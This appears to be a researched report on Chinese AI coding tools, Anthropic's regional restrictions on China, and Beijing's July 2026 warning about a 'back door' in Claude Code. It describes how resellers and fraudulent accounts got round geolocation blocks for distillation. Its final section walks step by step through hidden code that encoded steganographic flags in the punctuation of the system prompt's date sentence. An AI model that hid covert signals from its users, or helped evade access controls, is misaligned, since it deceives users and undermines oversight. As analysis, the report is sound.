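# Chinese AI coding tools and Beijing's July 2026 warning about Claude Code

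## What coding agents are, and why Claude Code was popular in China without being sold there

A coding agent is an AI system that reads a codebase, edits files, runs commands and checks the results with little human direction. Claude Code, made by the American company Anthropic, is one of the best known. On 8 July 2026 China's National Vulnerability Database, which the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees, warned that several versions of Claude Code contained a "back door". Analysts expected the warning to speed up Chinese developers' move to domestic tools, according to The Next Web's *China's coding tools gain as Claude Code is flagged* (2026).

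Four of those tools matter most here. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, makes Trae, a programming environment built around AI agents. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, makes Qoder, which grew out of an earlier assistant called Tongyi Lingma. Tencent, the maker of the messaging app WeChat, offers CodeBuddy through its cloud division. Zhipu, a Beijing AI developer also known as Z.ai, built ZCode as the official environment for its GLM-5.2 model.

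Anthropic never offered Claude Code in China. How much the four Chinese companies could gain from a warning against it therefore depends on how many developers in China were using it anyway, and why they kept using it.

### One request, step by step

Earlier coding assistants looked at the programmer's open file and suggested how to continue it. An agent works across a whole project. For example, a test in an online shop's code might fail because an invoice total is one cent too high, and the programmer types "fix the failing test". Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes the likely sequence. The agent runs the tests to see what fails, reads the error message, then finds and reads the relevant source files. It edits the code, perhaps changing where the program rounds the price, and runs the tests again. If the total is still wrong, it uses the new error message to try again.

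The language model in a coding agent produces only text, so it cannot open a file or start a test by itself. The harness does this. It is the software around the model that gives it tools, context and a working loop, so that it can act as an agent. When the model outputs a request to run a command, the harness checks the request first. *Components of A Coding Agent*, by the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka, lists the usual checks: whether the tool exists, whether the arguments are valid, whether the user has to approve the action, and whether the file lies inside the project. If the request passes, the harness runs the command and returns the output to the model as text.

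A passing test normally ends the loop, but it does not prove that the repair is right. The agent may have fixed the invoice in the test and broken another one. *Loop engineering*, Anthropic's guide to working with such loops, says that the agent returns something it has judged to work, and the user still directs each new turn.

Models read and write in tokens, units of text that are often part of a word, and suppliers usually charge by the token. The context window is the number of tokens a model can take into account at once. In a coding session, it must fit the conversation, the contents of files, the output of commands and the project's standing instructions. As the window fills up, Claude Code condenses the session into a summary, and Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the session may get lost. Raschka considers this management of context underrated. He thinks much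 of what looks like the quality of a model is the quality of the context that the harness supplies.

This accumulation also drives the cost, because each turn of the loop sends the collected text to the model again. *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*, Anthropic's announcement of the tool, lists the accompanying model at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. At that price, fixing a single bug in twenty turns of 50,000 input tokens each would use a million input tokens, which cost $3. Real bills are often lower because a good harness stores and reuses the text that does not change. Still, a programmer who works this way all day has reason to care about the price of tokens.

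### Model, harness and interface

The name of a coding product can cover a model, a harness and an interface. Anthropic's Claude and Zhipu's GLM are models, while Claude Code is, strictly speaking, a harness. The interface is where the programmer uses the agent. It may be an IDE (integrated development environment), the editor in which programmers write, run and debug code. It may also be a plugin inside someone else's IDE, or a command line, where the user types instructions into a text window. Claude Code started on the command line and now also runs in a desktop app, in IDE extensions and on the web, using the same loop in each.

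These parts can come from different suppliers. Some tools accept a custom API key, a credential that lets a user connect the tool to another company's model. According to The Next Web, Qoder is one of them, the Chinese version of Trae has a similar option, and ZCode can switch to OpenAI and Google models during a project. A developer can also stop using Claude Code but keep using a Claude model in another company's editor. This distinction matters because the July warning named versions of the harness but not the models.

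How much of an agent's performance comes from the model rather than the harness is an open question that matters to the Chinese companies. Raschka suspected that GLM-5, a predecessor of the model in ZCode, could perform about as well as the OpenAI and Anthropic models of its day in a comparable harness. He called this speculative, and added that models usually benefit from extra training for the specific harness they run in. If he is right, a company with a decent model could close much of the gap by improving the software around it, but otherwise better editors will not win over developers who want Claude.

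### What programmers saw in Claude Code

Anthropic released Claude Code as a limited research preview on 24 February 2025, the date the programmer Simon Willison (2025) recorded in his blog post *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*. The first version could search and read code, edit files, write and run tests, and send finished changes to GitHub, the site where many programmers store and share their work. It appealed to developers because they could hand over a whole task. Anthropic claimed that in early testing the tool completed in a single pass jobs that would normally take 45 minutes or more by hand. The company did not describe the jobs, so the figure is better read as advertising than as a measurement.

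The model behind the tool was also popular. In the launch announcement, Anthropic said its Sonnet models had been the preferred choice of developers worldwide since June 2024, and cited praise from companies that build coding products, including Cursor, Replit and Cognition. Anthropic chose those testimonials itself. The accounts from China are better evidence of the model's popularity, because users there had to go to some trouble to use Claude at all.

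### Anthropic's rules on China

Anthropic restricted where customers could use its models well before Claude Code existed. Its *Vertex Commercial Terms* (March 2024), which cover Claude as sold through Google's cloud platform, allow use only in "the countries and regions Anthropic currently supports". The general *Commercial Terms* limit business customers to a similar list of places. According to an Anthropic help page, the paid Claude Pro subscription is available only to people who are physically in a supported location. China is not a supported location, and Anthropic says its policy has always barred users based there.

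Press accounts give other dates. Bork (2026), in *China Warns of "Backdoor" in Claude Code*, says Anthropic has blocked users in mainland China and Hong Kong since July 2024, but cites no source. The March terms show that the territorial limit is older, so at most, Anthropic changed how it enforced the limit in July 2024.

Under the rule, a Chinese company could still buy access through a subsidiary in another country. Anthropic closed this gap on paper on 4 September 2025. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars service to any organisation whose ownership puts it under control from a country such as China, "regardless of where they operate". This includes any entity more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions. The ownership test does not consider the nationality of individual users.

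Anthropic gave two reasons for the change. Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, wherever their offices are, and these companies could use Claude to advance their own models through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The second reason applies to the makers of Chinese coding tools, which compete directly with Anthropic. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* cited a Financial Times assessment that the change could affect ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba. Anthropic already refused service inside China, so the new restriction for them was on their offices abroad. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic repeated that it offers no commercial access in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere.

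### Demand in spite of the rules

Many Chinese developers used Claude anyway, through intermediaries, resellers or their employers. In January 2026, the writer Afra Wang reported that none of the few dozen AI developers she had met in Shanghai, Hangzhou and nearby Liangzhu used a Chinese coding tool. They used Claude Code or other American products, such as OpenAI's Codex and the editor Cursor. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding quotes her in *Claude Code's Future in China?* (2026), an issue of his newsletter ChinAI. Wang acknowledged that confirmation bias probably played some part.

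Four months later the American AI researcher Nathan Lambert toured most of the leading Chinese labs, including Zhipu, and came away with a similar impression. His *Notes from inside China's AI labs*, published in Interconnects, describes most AI developers in the country as "obsessed with Claude". All of the researchers mentioned building with Claude, and some also mentioned building with their own companies' command-line tools. Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs* also describes technicians who used Claude Code to build their own models.

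These engineers and academics told WIRED that they preferred Claude to Chinese models for generating code because of its quality, according to the June 2026 report *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic's Geolocation Restrictions*. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who has studied the resale market, estimated that Chinese models were six to nine months behind American ones and said that developers could clearly feel the gap in coding. Raschka's question remains open, because anyone who compares Claude Code with a Chinese tool is comparing the model and the harness together.

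A pseudonymous post on the question-and-answer site Zhihu, translated by Ding, described an unspoken arrangement at China's big technology firms. According to the post, the firms could not buy Claude Code officially, so employees got access themselves, and managers ignored this or even reimbursed the cost. The post also claimed that the firms' programmers rarely used their own employers' coding tools, such as Qoder and CodeBuddy. This is a single account, but Ding thought it drew on inside knowledge, and other reporting fits it. OODA Loop's *Anthropic moves to close loopholes that allow Chinese access to Claude* cites people familiar with the matter as saying that Ant Group, the payments company affiliated with Alibaba, gave employees corporate Claude accounts. Ollie Chang's *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (2026) names ByteDance, the maker of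 Trae, alongside Ant.

The scale is much harder to estimate. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that a single reseller network had run more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. That suggests a sizeable business, but the network mixed ordinary customers' requests with traffic from labs collecting Claude's answers for distillation, and Anthropic did not say how much of the traffic came from each. Anthropic also attributed about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges to three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, but those figures measure alleged copying and give little indication of how much people used Claude for everyday programming.

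*Real Money, Fake Models*, a March 2026 study of unofficial access to restricted models, traces part of the demand to researchers in places such as China, who face both regional blocks and prices set for businesses. The study mainly examines sellers who misstate which model they supply, so some people who paid for Claude may have received something else. An occupant of an office building in Beijing's Haidian district said that six of the building's roughly 30 tenants sold access to Claude, according to The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*.

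None of this is a count of Chinese Claude Code users. The testimony is consistent, but it comes mostly from AI labs, start-ups and large internet companies, where people follow new models closely and have colleagues who know how to get them. Programmers at provincial banks or state-owned manufacturers may never have used Claude, and a warning against it would change little for them.

Developers who lost access to Claude Code did not necessarily switch to a Chinese product. The co-founder of a Beijing start-up lost his access within days of Anthropic starting to ask some customers for a government-issued photo ID and a picture of themselves. Juro Osawa of The Information, who reported the case, could not establish whether the new check was the cause. The co-founder spent the weekend switching to OpenAI's Codex. OpenAI also bars customers in China, but it did not ask him for identification.

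## How the Chinese tools grew before the warning, from first assistants to June 2026

Zhipu, Alibaba and Tencent were working on AI for programmers well before Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025. Their early products were code-completion assistants, which suggested the next few lines but left the programmer most of the work that a coding agent would do.

In 2022 Zhipu released CodeGeeX, which The Next Web counts among China's earliest coding assistants. Zhipu trained it with Huawei's MindSpore software on Huawei's Ascend processors, so the project did not depend on American chips. Alibaba followed in late 2023 with Tongyi Lingma, the predecessor of Qoder. The search company Baidu has an assistant called Comate, and SenseTime, known for image recognition, has one called Raccoon. Tencent began investing in AI coding in 2022, according to *腾讯打响“桌面”争夺战* (楷楷, 2026), an article about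 the company's push into office software.

### Custom projects and chatbots, up to early 2025

These companies gained little from starting early. In October 2024 the American start-up Bolt.new launched an AI coding product that ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Four weeks later its annualised revenue (recent sales projected over a full year) had reached $4 million. At about the same time, the AI coding team at one large Chinese company was "fairly idle" and did not need to work overtime. Another company was taking on custom projects and sending teams to work on site with customers. Several others were preparing the cash giveaways that Chinese internet companies run at Lunar New Year. The comparison comes from 数智前线's *腾讯、阿里、字节的两场仗* (2026), an article based on interviews with people at Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Zhipu and Huawei, many of them anonymous.

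Chinese customers wanted the technology. An employee of Baidu's cloud division told 数智前线 that AI for writing code ranked near the top of the 2024 procurement records, in both the number and value of contracts. The main buyers were financial firms, internet companies, traditional software houses and manufacturers. But much of the money paid for custom development and on-site support, which need more engineers for every new contract, while a subscription product can be sold to the next customer almost unchanged. Alibaba's Tongyi Lingma team maintained a standard product while also taking custom work, and earned little relative to what it spent. Zhipu expanded its team for government and corporate projects in 2024.

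Until the middle of 2025, the leaders of ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent, Zhipu and Baidu measured their companies mainly against OpenAI. A Zhipu employee recalled that they did whatever OpenAI did, from general-purpose chat to generating images and video. Some people inside the companies expected agents, though. In January 2025, a month before Claude Code appeared, Ding Yu, the head of Alibaba's Tongyi Lingma, told 数智前线 that his next goals were autonomous programming and teams in which 20 programmers would direct 10 AI programmers. His plans had to wait because Alibaba's priorities that year were open models and a general assistant for the public.

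### The launches of 2025

ByteDance released Trae abroad in January 2025 and a Chinese edition in March. The brokerage 信达证券 (2026) describes it as a complete IDE built on VS Code, Microsoft's widely used editor. ByteDance therefore controlled the whole window the programmer worked in and could add agents without asking another company for access.

Zhipu changed course for a different reason. In January 2025 the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that drew worldwide attention. Tang Jie, the scientist behind Zhipu, concluded that the race to build a better chatbot was largely over and that the remaining work was mostly engineering. After many late-night arguments, his team focused on coding and agents. This work led to GLM-4.5, released in July 2025, which combined reasoning, coding and tool use. One employee recalled that the business side was still seeking government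 contracts at that point, because the company needed cash flow before it could list on the stock market.

Two other coding models came out that month. The start-up Moonshot released Kimi K2 on 11 July, and Alibaba released Qwen3-Coder on 23 July and immediately halved its price. Yicai's *AliCloud, Other Chinese Internet Giants Cut AI Coding Model Prices* put the average price of Chinese coding models after the cuts at about a fifth of what the biggest foreign rivals charged. An industry expert quoted in the article thought the companies were giving up short-term profit to win developers' loyalty. Programmers in China thus had a cheap domestic alternative a year before the warning about Claude Code.

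According to 数智前线, the revenue of Claude Code and of Cursor, an American AI code editor, finally persuaded managers at the large companies to act. At Alibaba, Ding Yu gathered people from several teams, who worked behind closed doors for some months with Cursor as their benchmark. Alibaba launched Qoder in August 2025.

Sources give different dates for Tencent's launch of CodeBuddy. 楷楷 places its release in 2024, while 数智前线 gives September 2025 but also says that Tencent developed CodeBuddy around 2023. The most likely explanation is that Tencent used the name for several products in turn, and that the earlier dates refer to an assistant and the 2025 date to a version that could act as an agent.

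Also in September 2025, Anthropic extended its restrictions to Chinese-owned companies abroad. Zhipu quickly published a plan to help Claude users move to its own models. According to 数智前线, the accompanying coding plan cost 20 yuan a month, about a seventh of the price of Claude Pro. A coding plan is a flat-rate subscription to a model for programming, with a usage quota. By December, press reports put Zhipu's annualised revenue from this kind of business above 100 million yuan. Revenue of 100 million yuan would take a little over 400,000 subscribers at the entry price, or fewer if some chose more expensive plans.

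The episode is the closest precedent for July 2026, since it too combined a political obstacle to using Claude with a ready offer from a Chinese company. That combination makes it hard to tell how much the obstacle itself drove programmers to switch. Zhipu had released a much better model two months before Anthropic's announcement, and its plan was cheap enough to attract programmers who had never paid for Claude. No one has published how many of the subscribers came from Anthropic. The plan sold access to a model, which subscribers could use in any harness that accepted it, so Zhipu's subscription sales did not necessarily bring Chinese editors more users.

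ByteDance added an enterprise edition of Trae at the end of 2025 and won customers with several thousand seats. The large companies then shifted their attention back to chatbots. For the Lunar New Year holiday, Tencent set aside 1 billion yuan for cash gifts through its Yuanbao assistant, Baidu offered 500 million yuan, and Alibaba spent 3 billion yuan giving away milk tea through its Qwen app.

In the first half of 2026 the makers of coding tools also turned to office workers. Alibaba opened QoderWork for public testing on 12 February, Tencent launched WorkBuddy, an agent for people who do not program, on 9 March, and ByteDance renamed its agent product Trae SOLO as Trae Work on 9 June, according to *这届AI办公，名字比产品还难用* (姚, 2026). ByteDance's team had noticed that people were using a programmer's tool to write product requirements, process data and plan marketing campaigns. Moonshot's founder,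 Yang Zhilin, gave the commercial reason in June, saying that the world has about 30 million programmers and more than a billion knowledge workers. He estimated, however, that programming still consumed over 90 percent of the tokens that models processed.

Over the same months, the companies began to move users from free to paid plans. By then, ByteDance was also openly competing with Anthropic. On 10 June 2026, four weeks before Beijing's warning, a manager at BytePlus, ByteDance's enterprise technology arm, told a conference in Singapore that Trae's competitors were Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex (Chen, 2026, *ByteDance takes direct aim at Claude Code and Codex at SuperAI Singapore*).

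### Why the large companies started late

The people who spoke to 数智前线 agree that China's large companies lost time before the middle of 2025. They disagree about why.

The Zhipu employee blamed strategy, saying that programming looked like a small specialist market next to OpenAI, which was worth $300 billion. Anthropic had bet on programming. By its own account, published in July 2026, its first product in 2021 was a programming assistant for VS Code, and by early 2022 its researchers had built a platform for training models to complete software tasks alone. Huang Tiejun, who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute, thinks every developer of language models valued code from the beginning, but some valued it more. He said that code made up over a third of Anthropic's training data, some 4.2 trillion tokens, with about half of it from commercial software.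 Huang is an outsider, and AI companies usually keep such figures secret.

Custom contracts made the problem worse. They brought in money but not fast growth, and inside a large company a team that grows slowly gets less staff and computing power than other teams. With fewer people, the team could not build the standard product that might have grown faster. A developer at one of the companies remembered a coding team of only a few dozen people.

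A third explanation is that Anthropic gets better training data from its users. An employee who works on Huawei's own coding product argued that training methods are no longer the obstacle, and that Anthropic's advantage comes from the cycle between product and model. In his account, Claude Code's users generate instructions, tests and code reviews, Anthropic trains on them under its agreements with users, and the better model attracts more users. Public code on GitHub cannot replace this data, because it contains the finished program and very little of the reasoning and failed attempts behind it. A large company cannot simply use its own code either. Another insider described those archives as smaller than outsiders imagine, uneven in quality and full of old patches. Yao Shunyu, an AI researcher who joined Tencent at the end of 2025, proposed a shared system to feed data from the company's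 operations back into its Hunyuan model. The claim about Anthropic's practice comes from a competitor, but the general point is sound, and it implies that each month without users also left the Chinese companies with less material to train their next model.

One senior employee of a large company objected to the idea that Chinese coding tools were bad. He said that Claude was simply too good and that Chinese suppliers were held back by a lack of computing power, since Anthropic had more GPUs, the processors used to train and run models, than all of them combined. He gave no figures. Others in the industry told 数智前线 that the gap begins with basic innovation, which seems to conflict with the Huawei employee's view that training methods are a solved problem.

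A shortage of chips is a weak explanation for the late start, whatever its importance later. A coding team with nothing to do in the autumn of 2024 lacked management's attention before it lacked processors. Zhipu and Moonshot had far fewer resources than Alibaba or ByteDance, but got ahead of them in coding models once they decided to concentrate on it. The large companies then offered the start-ups' open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, in their own coding plans. One observer noted that Google, too, had no strong coding product at that stage, although it had enough models, chips, people and code.

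Chips and data probably matter more for the quality of the models. Alibaba needed only months to build Qoder after its managers made it a priority, but no company could produce a rival to Claude as quickly. Liu Yi, the Tencent Cloud vice-president in charge of CodeBuddy, conceded that no Chinese model had the abilities of Claude Opus, Anthropic's strongest model line at the time, but said there had been hardly any gap in product features since mid-2025. If he is right, the Chinese companies had little left to gain from improving the harness. His evidence is thin, though. He cited Tencent's own tests, in which CodeBuddy's harness scored no lower than OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, but he cited no comparison with Claude Code.

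### Trae's users before the warning

ByteDance has given the clearest figures for any of the four tools. It said that by the end of 2025 Trae had more than 6 million registered users and 1.6 million monthly active users, or roughly one in four. A headline in 雷峰网's *AI coding* collection, dated 12 June and evidently from 2025, had reported over 1 million monthly active users. On these figures, the number of active users grew by about 60 percent in half a year.

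Both year-end figures are worldwide. The brokerage 信达证券 says Trae has users in nearly 200 countries and regions, and ByteDance did not say how many were in China. Only the users in China matter for judging what a Chinese warning could change. For comparison, the same brokerage says GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, had more than 20 million cumulative users by July 2025.

数智前线 wrote that the personal edition of Trae had the most users in China and that the number in June 2026 was about 8 million. It did not say whether these were accounts or active users, or whether the number covered China or the world. If it is a worldwide total of registrations, Trae grew by about a third in six months, or some 330,000 accounts a month. If it covers only China, the growth was faster, and the number is not really comparable with the earlier one.

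The 8 million figure is unlikely to be a count of monthly active users, because that would mean a fivefold increase in half a year. The research firm Analysys also recorded only 12.79 million visits to the Chinese edition of Trae in June 2026. That would be fewer than two visits per user in the month, which is very few for a tool that programmers use for work. A count of registrations fits better, because most people who open an account do not come back.

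If the 8 million figure counts registrations, Trae could have expected about 2 million more accounts by the end of December 2026 at its existing pace, for a total of around 10 million, even without Beijing's warning. Growth of that size after July would therefore not be evidence that the warning had any effect.

A comparable starting point for Qoder is harder to find. 新浪财经's *报告：阿里领跑中国AI编程市场* (2026) gives it more than 5 million users worldwide, but is dated 16 July, eight days after the warning. Nearly all of those users must have arrived before the warning. Like Trae's 8 million, the figure is given without a definition.

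### What the revenue ranking measures

Alibaba earned more from AI coding tools in China in 2025 than the next four sellers combined, according to a ranking by the market research company IDC. Chinese media published the results on 16 July 2026. 钛媒体's *阿里距离AI Coding两连冠只差5个月* puts Alibaba's Qoder at 47.6 percent of revenue, followed by Zhipu's CodeGeeX at 11.5, SenseTime's Raccoon at 10.5, Tencent's CodeBuddy at 6.9 and Baidu's Comate at 6.0.

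IDC valued the market they shared at only 399 million yuan (about $55 million) in 2025 and expected it to reach 1.173 billion yuan by the end of 2026, according to 叶 (2026), in *IDC报告：2025年中国AI编程市场规模为3.99亿元*. Alibaba's 47.6% share was therefore worth about 190 million yuan. Cursor alone passed $1 billion in annualised revenue in November 2025, according to 信达证券. Alibaba's milk-tea promotion cost 3 billion yuan, more than seven times IDC's figure for the whole country's spending on coding tools, which partly explains why coding teams struggled to get their managers' attention.

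Qoder in its present form cannot have earned all of the 190 million yuan, because Alibaba launched it in August, less than five months before the end of the year IDC measured. 叶 and 新浪财经 both attribute the 47.6 percent to Alibaba, and the figure presumably includes what Tongyi Lingma earned from business customers, some of whom had used it for more than a year.

IDC's count is also narrow. According to 钛媒体, it includes only subscription fees that customers pay separately for a coding tool, and excludes three kinds of use:

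- tools that a cloud provider bundles with its servers
- tools that a company builds and uses itself
- models that developers reach through an API, the connection by which one program sends requests to another and pays by the token

The IDC ranking excludes a large amount of use. 楷楷 reports that more than 90 percent of Tencent's engineers work with CodeBuddy, and none of that work shows up as revenue. Zhipu earned 190 million yuan from its open platform and API in 2025, according to Wallstreetcn's *KNOWLEDGE ATLAS 2025 Revenue Surges 132%* (2026), which uses Zhipu's listed English name. That equals Alibaba's entire implied revenue in the IDC ranking and is about four times the 46 million yuan implied for CodeGeeX. The API figure covers every use of Zhipu's models, so only part of it comes from programming, but a ranking that counted API sales could still look quite different below first place,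 and perhaps at the top too.

钛媒体 is openly sceptical of Alibaba's publicity, comparing the ranking to a business card and saying the company chose both the year and the measure. Most suppliers were still giving their tools away in 2025 to gain users, so Alibaba led in subscriptions when the others had hardly started selling them. 钛媒体 also suggests that Alibaba advertised the result because a certified market share earns points when a bank or a government office scores bids for a contract. One technology blogger said Alibaba was still first by revenue in mid-July 2026, but gave no figures.

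IDC forecasts that the market will nearly triple in a year, but that is also not necessarily a sign of many new users or an effect of the warning. Revenue can rise without any new users if companies start charging people who already use their tools.

### Why Trae is missing from the top five

Trae probably had more users in China than any other domestic coding tool, yet it does not appear among IDC's five leaders. IDC was aware of Trae, since its November 2025 document on AI in China compared Trae's performance in C++ and Java with that of Qoder, CodeBuddy, CodeGeeX, Comate and Raccoon (IDC, 2025).

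The simplest explanation is that ByteDance sold very few subscriptions in China that year. It introduced the enterprise edition only at the end of 2025, which left almost no time for sales to companies. A ranking of the Chinese market would also exclude what foreign users paid and any use by ByteDance's own programmers. If IDC included Trae, Trae's share was no higher than Baidu's 6.0 percent, or about 24 million yuan. That is at most 15 yuan for each of 1.6 million monthly active users over the whole year, less than the price of one month of Zhipu's cheapest coding plan.

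IDC's definitions may also have excluded Trae, for instance if ByteDance supplied it to companies together with cloud services. Either way, Trae's absence is weak evidence of how many programmers used it.

### Visits in June 2026

Analysys's report on the second quarter of 2026 counts visits to 17 desktop products in China, which together received more than 60 million in June. According to 鞭牛士's *腾讯WorkBuddy单月访问量破2000万* (2026), the leaders were Tencent's WorkBuddy with 20.97 million, the Chinese edition of Trae's IDE with 12.79 million and Alibaba's QoderWork with 7.88 million.

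These numbers cover the last full month before the warning, but Analysys was studying office agents rather than coding tools. Of the top three, only Trae's IDE is mainly for programmers. Alibaba's entry is QoderWork, its office product, not the Qoder coding environment. Zhu (2026), in *China's desktop AI*, puts all of Alibaba's products in the ranking at 9.2 million visits, which leaves only about 1.3 million for everything except QoderWork. Some of those visits went to Wukong, Alibaba's office agent for companies, so Analysys very likely did not count the Qoder coding environment at all.

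The published figures give only an upper limit for CodeBuddy's visits. Tencent's products had about 32.6 million visits altogether. Subtracting WorkBuddy's visits leaves about 11.6 million for CodeBuddy and two other Tencent agents, QClaw and Marvis. Because QoderWork came third, CodeBuddy must have had fewer than 7.88 million visits, and therefore fewer than Trae.

Zhu warns that the figures count interactions with a desktop program, not individual users, paying customers or revenue. One person who opens a tool ten times a day produces about 300 visits a month. 钛媒体 jokes that Alibaba's 131,462 full-time employees could lift QoderWork past WorkBuddy by themselves. Each would need to make about 100 extra visits a month, or a little over three a day.

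The table sets the two rankings side by side. The revenue figures are IDC's shares multiplied by its total for the market.

| Company | Share of 2025 revenue (IDC) | Implied revenue, yuan | Desktop visits, June 2026 (Analysys) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 47.6% (Qoder) | 190 million | 7.88 million (QoderWork) |
| Zhipu | 11.5% (CodeGeeX) | 46 million | no figure published |
| SenseTime | 10.5% (Raccoon) | 42 million | no figure published |
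| Tencent | 6.9% (CodeBuddy) | 28 million | 20.97 million (WorkBuddy); CodeBuddy below 7.88 million |
| Baidu | 6.0% (Comate) | 24 million | no figure published |
| ByteDance | outside the top five (Trae) | under 24 million, if included | 12.79 million (Trae IDE, Chinese edition) |

Alibaba could lead in revenue while ByteDance led in users because the two companies had different customers. Alibaba sold to large organisations through its cloud business, and 新浪财经 names the carmaker FAW and the brokerage CITIC Securities among Qoder's clients. One such contract can bring in more revenue than thousands of students trying a free editor. ByteDance attracted individual users first and started charging later. Tencent's position depends almost entirely on whether WorkBuddy counts as a coding tool, since most of its users do not use it to write software.

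A programmer's departure from Claude Code would also affect each measure differently. Suppose a programmer in Hangzhou had deleted it on the day of the warning and opened a free Trae account. ByteDance would have gained one registered user, and would have kept counting that user even if the programmer gave up after a week. Trae's monthly active users would have risen by one for July, and for August only if the programmer used it again that month. Analysys might have recorded dozens of visits or just one, and IDC would have recorded no revenue. A programmer who kept several tools installed might quite plausibly have had a Trae account already and just started using it all day, which would have changed only the number of visits.

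## The hidden tracking code, Alibaba's ban and Beijing's warning, June and July 2026

The code that Beijing called a back door was a small addition to Claude Code that marked requests that appeared to come through Chinese companies or through resellers of Claude. Anthropic shipped it in early April 2026, during a dispute with Chinese AI labs over distillation, and removed it around 1 July, after two developers had published what it did. The dispute also helps to explain why Alibaba banned Claude Code six days before the NVDB issued its warning.

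### The distillation accusations

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of distillation, attributing more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. MiniMax and Moonshot targeted Claude's coding and tool-use skills. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic said it had identified the labs with high confidence from IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, what other companies had seen on their own platforms. It did not publish those records, so outsiders cannot check the attribution.

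According to Anthropic, the labs accessed Claude through commercial resellers, who replaced each banned account with a new one. The company said it was developing safeguards in its products, API and models to make Claude's answers less useful for distillation, but did not describe them. Less than six weeks later, Claude Code began marking requests.

Anthropic made a larger accusation in a 10 June letter to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren. It said operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen lab had used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June. It called this the largest known attack of its kind on the company. Freifeld (2026) reported the letter for Reuters two weeks later in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters.

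Those figures average about 640,000 exchanges a day, but only about 26 per account. A coding agent can send that many requests while fixing one or two bugs, so volume alone was unlikely to expose any single account. Anthropic therefore had a reason to look for other signs of where requests came from. The marking code was in Claude Code throughout those 45 days, but it is unknown whether it helped uncover the campaign.

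### Two developers find the code

A developer who writes as Thereallo took apart an installed copy of Claude Code, version 2.1.196, while inspecting it for privacy reasons. *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests* (Thereallo, 2026), published on 30 June, reproduces the relevant functions. Steganography means hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary, in this case a sentence giving the date.

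At about the same time, a Reddit user called LegitMichel777 posted the same discovery, accusing Anthropic in the title of embedding "spyware". According to the technology site KOCPC, he had noticed that version 2.1.196 switched off a feature called Remote Control when he used a proxy, so he examined the program to find out why. News outlets disagree about who was first. The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* (2026) credits LegitMichel777, while Ars Technica (2026) credits Thereallo. The two developers' accounts of the code are consistent.

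Other programmers soon checked the finding. In *Claude Code Is Quietly Fingerprinting China-Linked API Routers*, Schmalbach (2026) compared successive releases and found an ordinary date sentence in version 2.1.90 and the marking code in 2.1.91. Security researcher Adnane Khan confirmed the behaviour in three of the June versions, according to Agentpedia's *The Claude Code Hidden-Signal Story, Explained* (2026). The code's existence is therefore not in doubt, and Anthropic never denied it.

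### How the code marked a request

Claude Code sends the model a set of background instructions, the system prompt, along with the user's request. One sentence in it tells the model the date, for example "Today's date is 2026-06-30." The marking code could change the punctuation of that sentence. It worked as follows:

1. Claude Code read a setting called ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL, which holds the internet address for its requests. If the setting was empty or contained Anthropic's own address, the code stopped there and the date sentence stayed normal.
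2. If the setting contained any other address, the code compared it with a hidden list of 147 domains.
3. It also searched the address for any of 11 keywords connected with Chinese AI companies.
4. It checked whether the computer's time zone was set to Shanghai or Urumqi, the two zones for mainland China.
5. It then wrote the date sentence, choosing the apostrophe in "Today's" according to the two address checks and the separator in the date according to the time zone.

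The domain list included Chinese companies such as Baidu, Alibaba, Ant Group and ByteDance, as well as services with names like claude-opus.top and openclaude.me that evidently offered access to Claude. The first entry was "cn", which covered every address in China's national domain because the code also matched any address that ended in a listed domain.

The keywords included "deepseek", "moonshot", "minimax", "zhipu" and "xaminim", which is "minimax" backwards. Two others, "dashscope" and "volces", belong to the model services of Alibaba and ByteDance. The code therefore checked for three of the four companies whose coding tools compete with Claude Code in China, but not for the fourth, Tencent.

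Anthropic had scrambled both lists with a simple reversible method, so a search for "baidu" in the program would have found nothing. Anyone who read the code could undo the scrambling, as both Thereallo and Schmalbach did.

The apostrophe had four possible forms, which look almost the same on screen but are different characters to a computer. The date could contain hyphens or slashes. The table shows all the combinations.

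| Result of the address check | Time zone elsewhere | Time zone Shanghai or Urumqi |
|---|---|---|
| No match | straight apostrophe, 2026-06-30 | straight apostrophe, 2026/06/30 |
| Listed domain only | right single quotation mark, 2026-06-30 | right single quotation mark, 2026/06/30 |
| AI keyword only | modifier letter apostrophe, 2026-06-30 | modifier letter apostrophe, 2026/06/30 |
| Listed domain and AI keyword | modifier letter prime, 2026-06-30 | modifier letter prime, 2026/06/30 |

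Four possible apostrophes and two possible separators give eight combinations, so the sentence could carry three bits of information. That is enough to answer three yes-or-no questions: whether the address was on the domain list, whether it contained a keyword, and whether the computer was on Chinese time. The marker did not contain a name, a city or the address itself, or identify which of the 147 domains had matched.

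Schmalbach reproduced the function on his own computer. With a DeepSeek address outside the "cn" domain and the clock on Berlin time, he got a changed apostrophe and normal hyphens. With deepseek.cn and Shanghai time, he got the fourth apostrophe and slashes.

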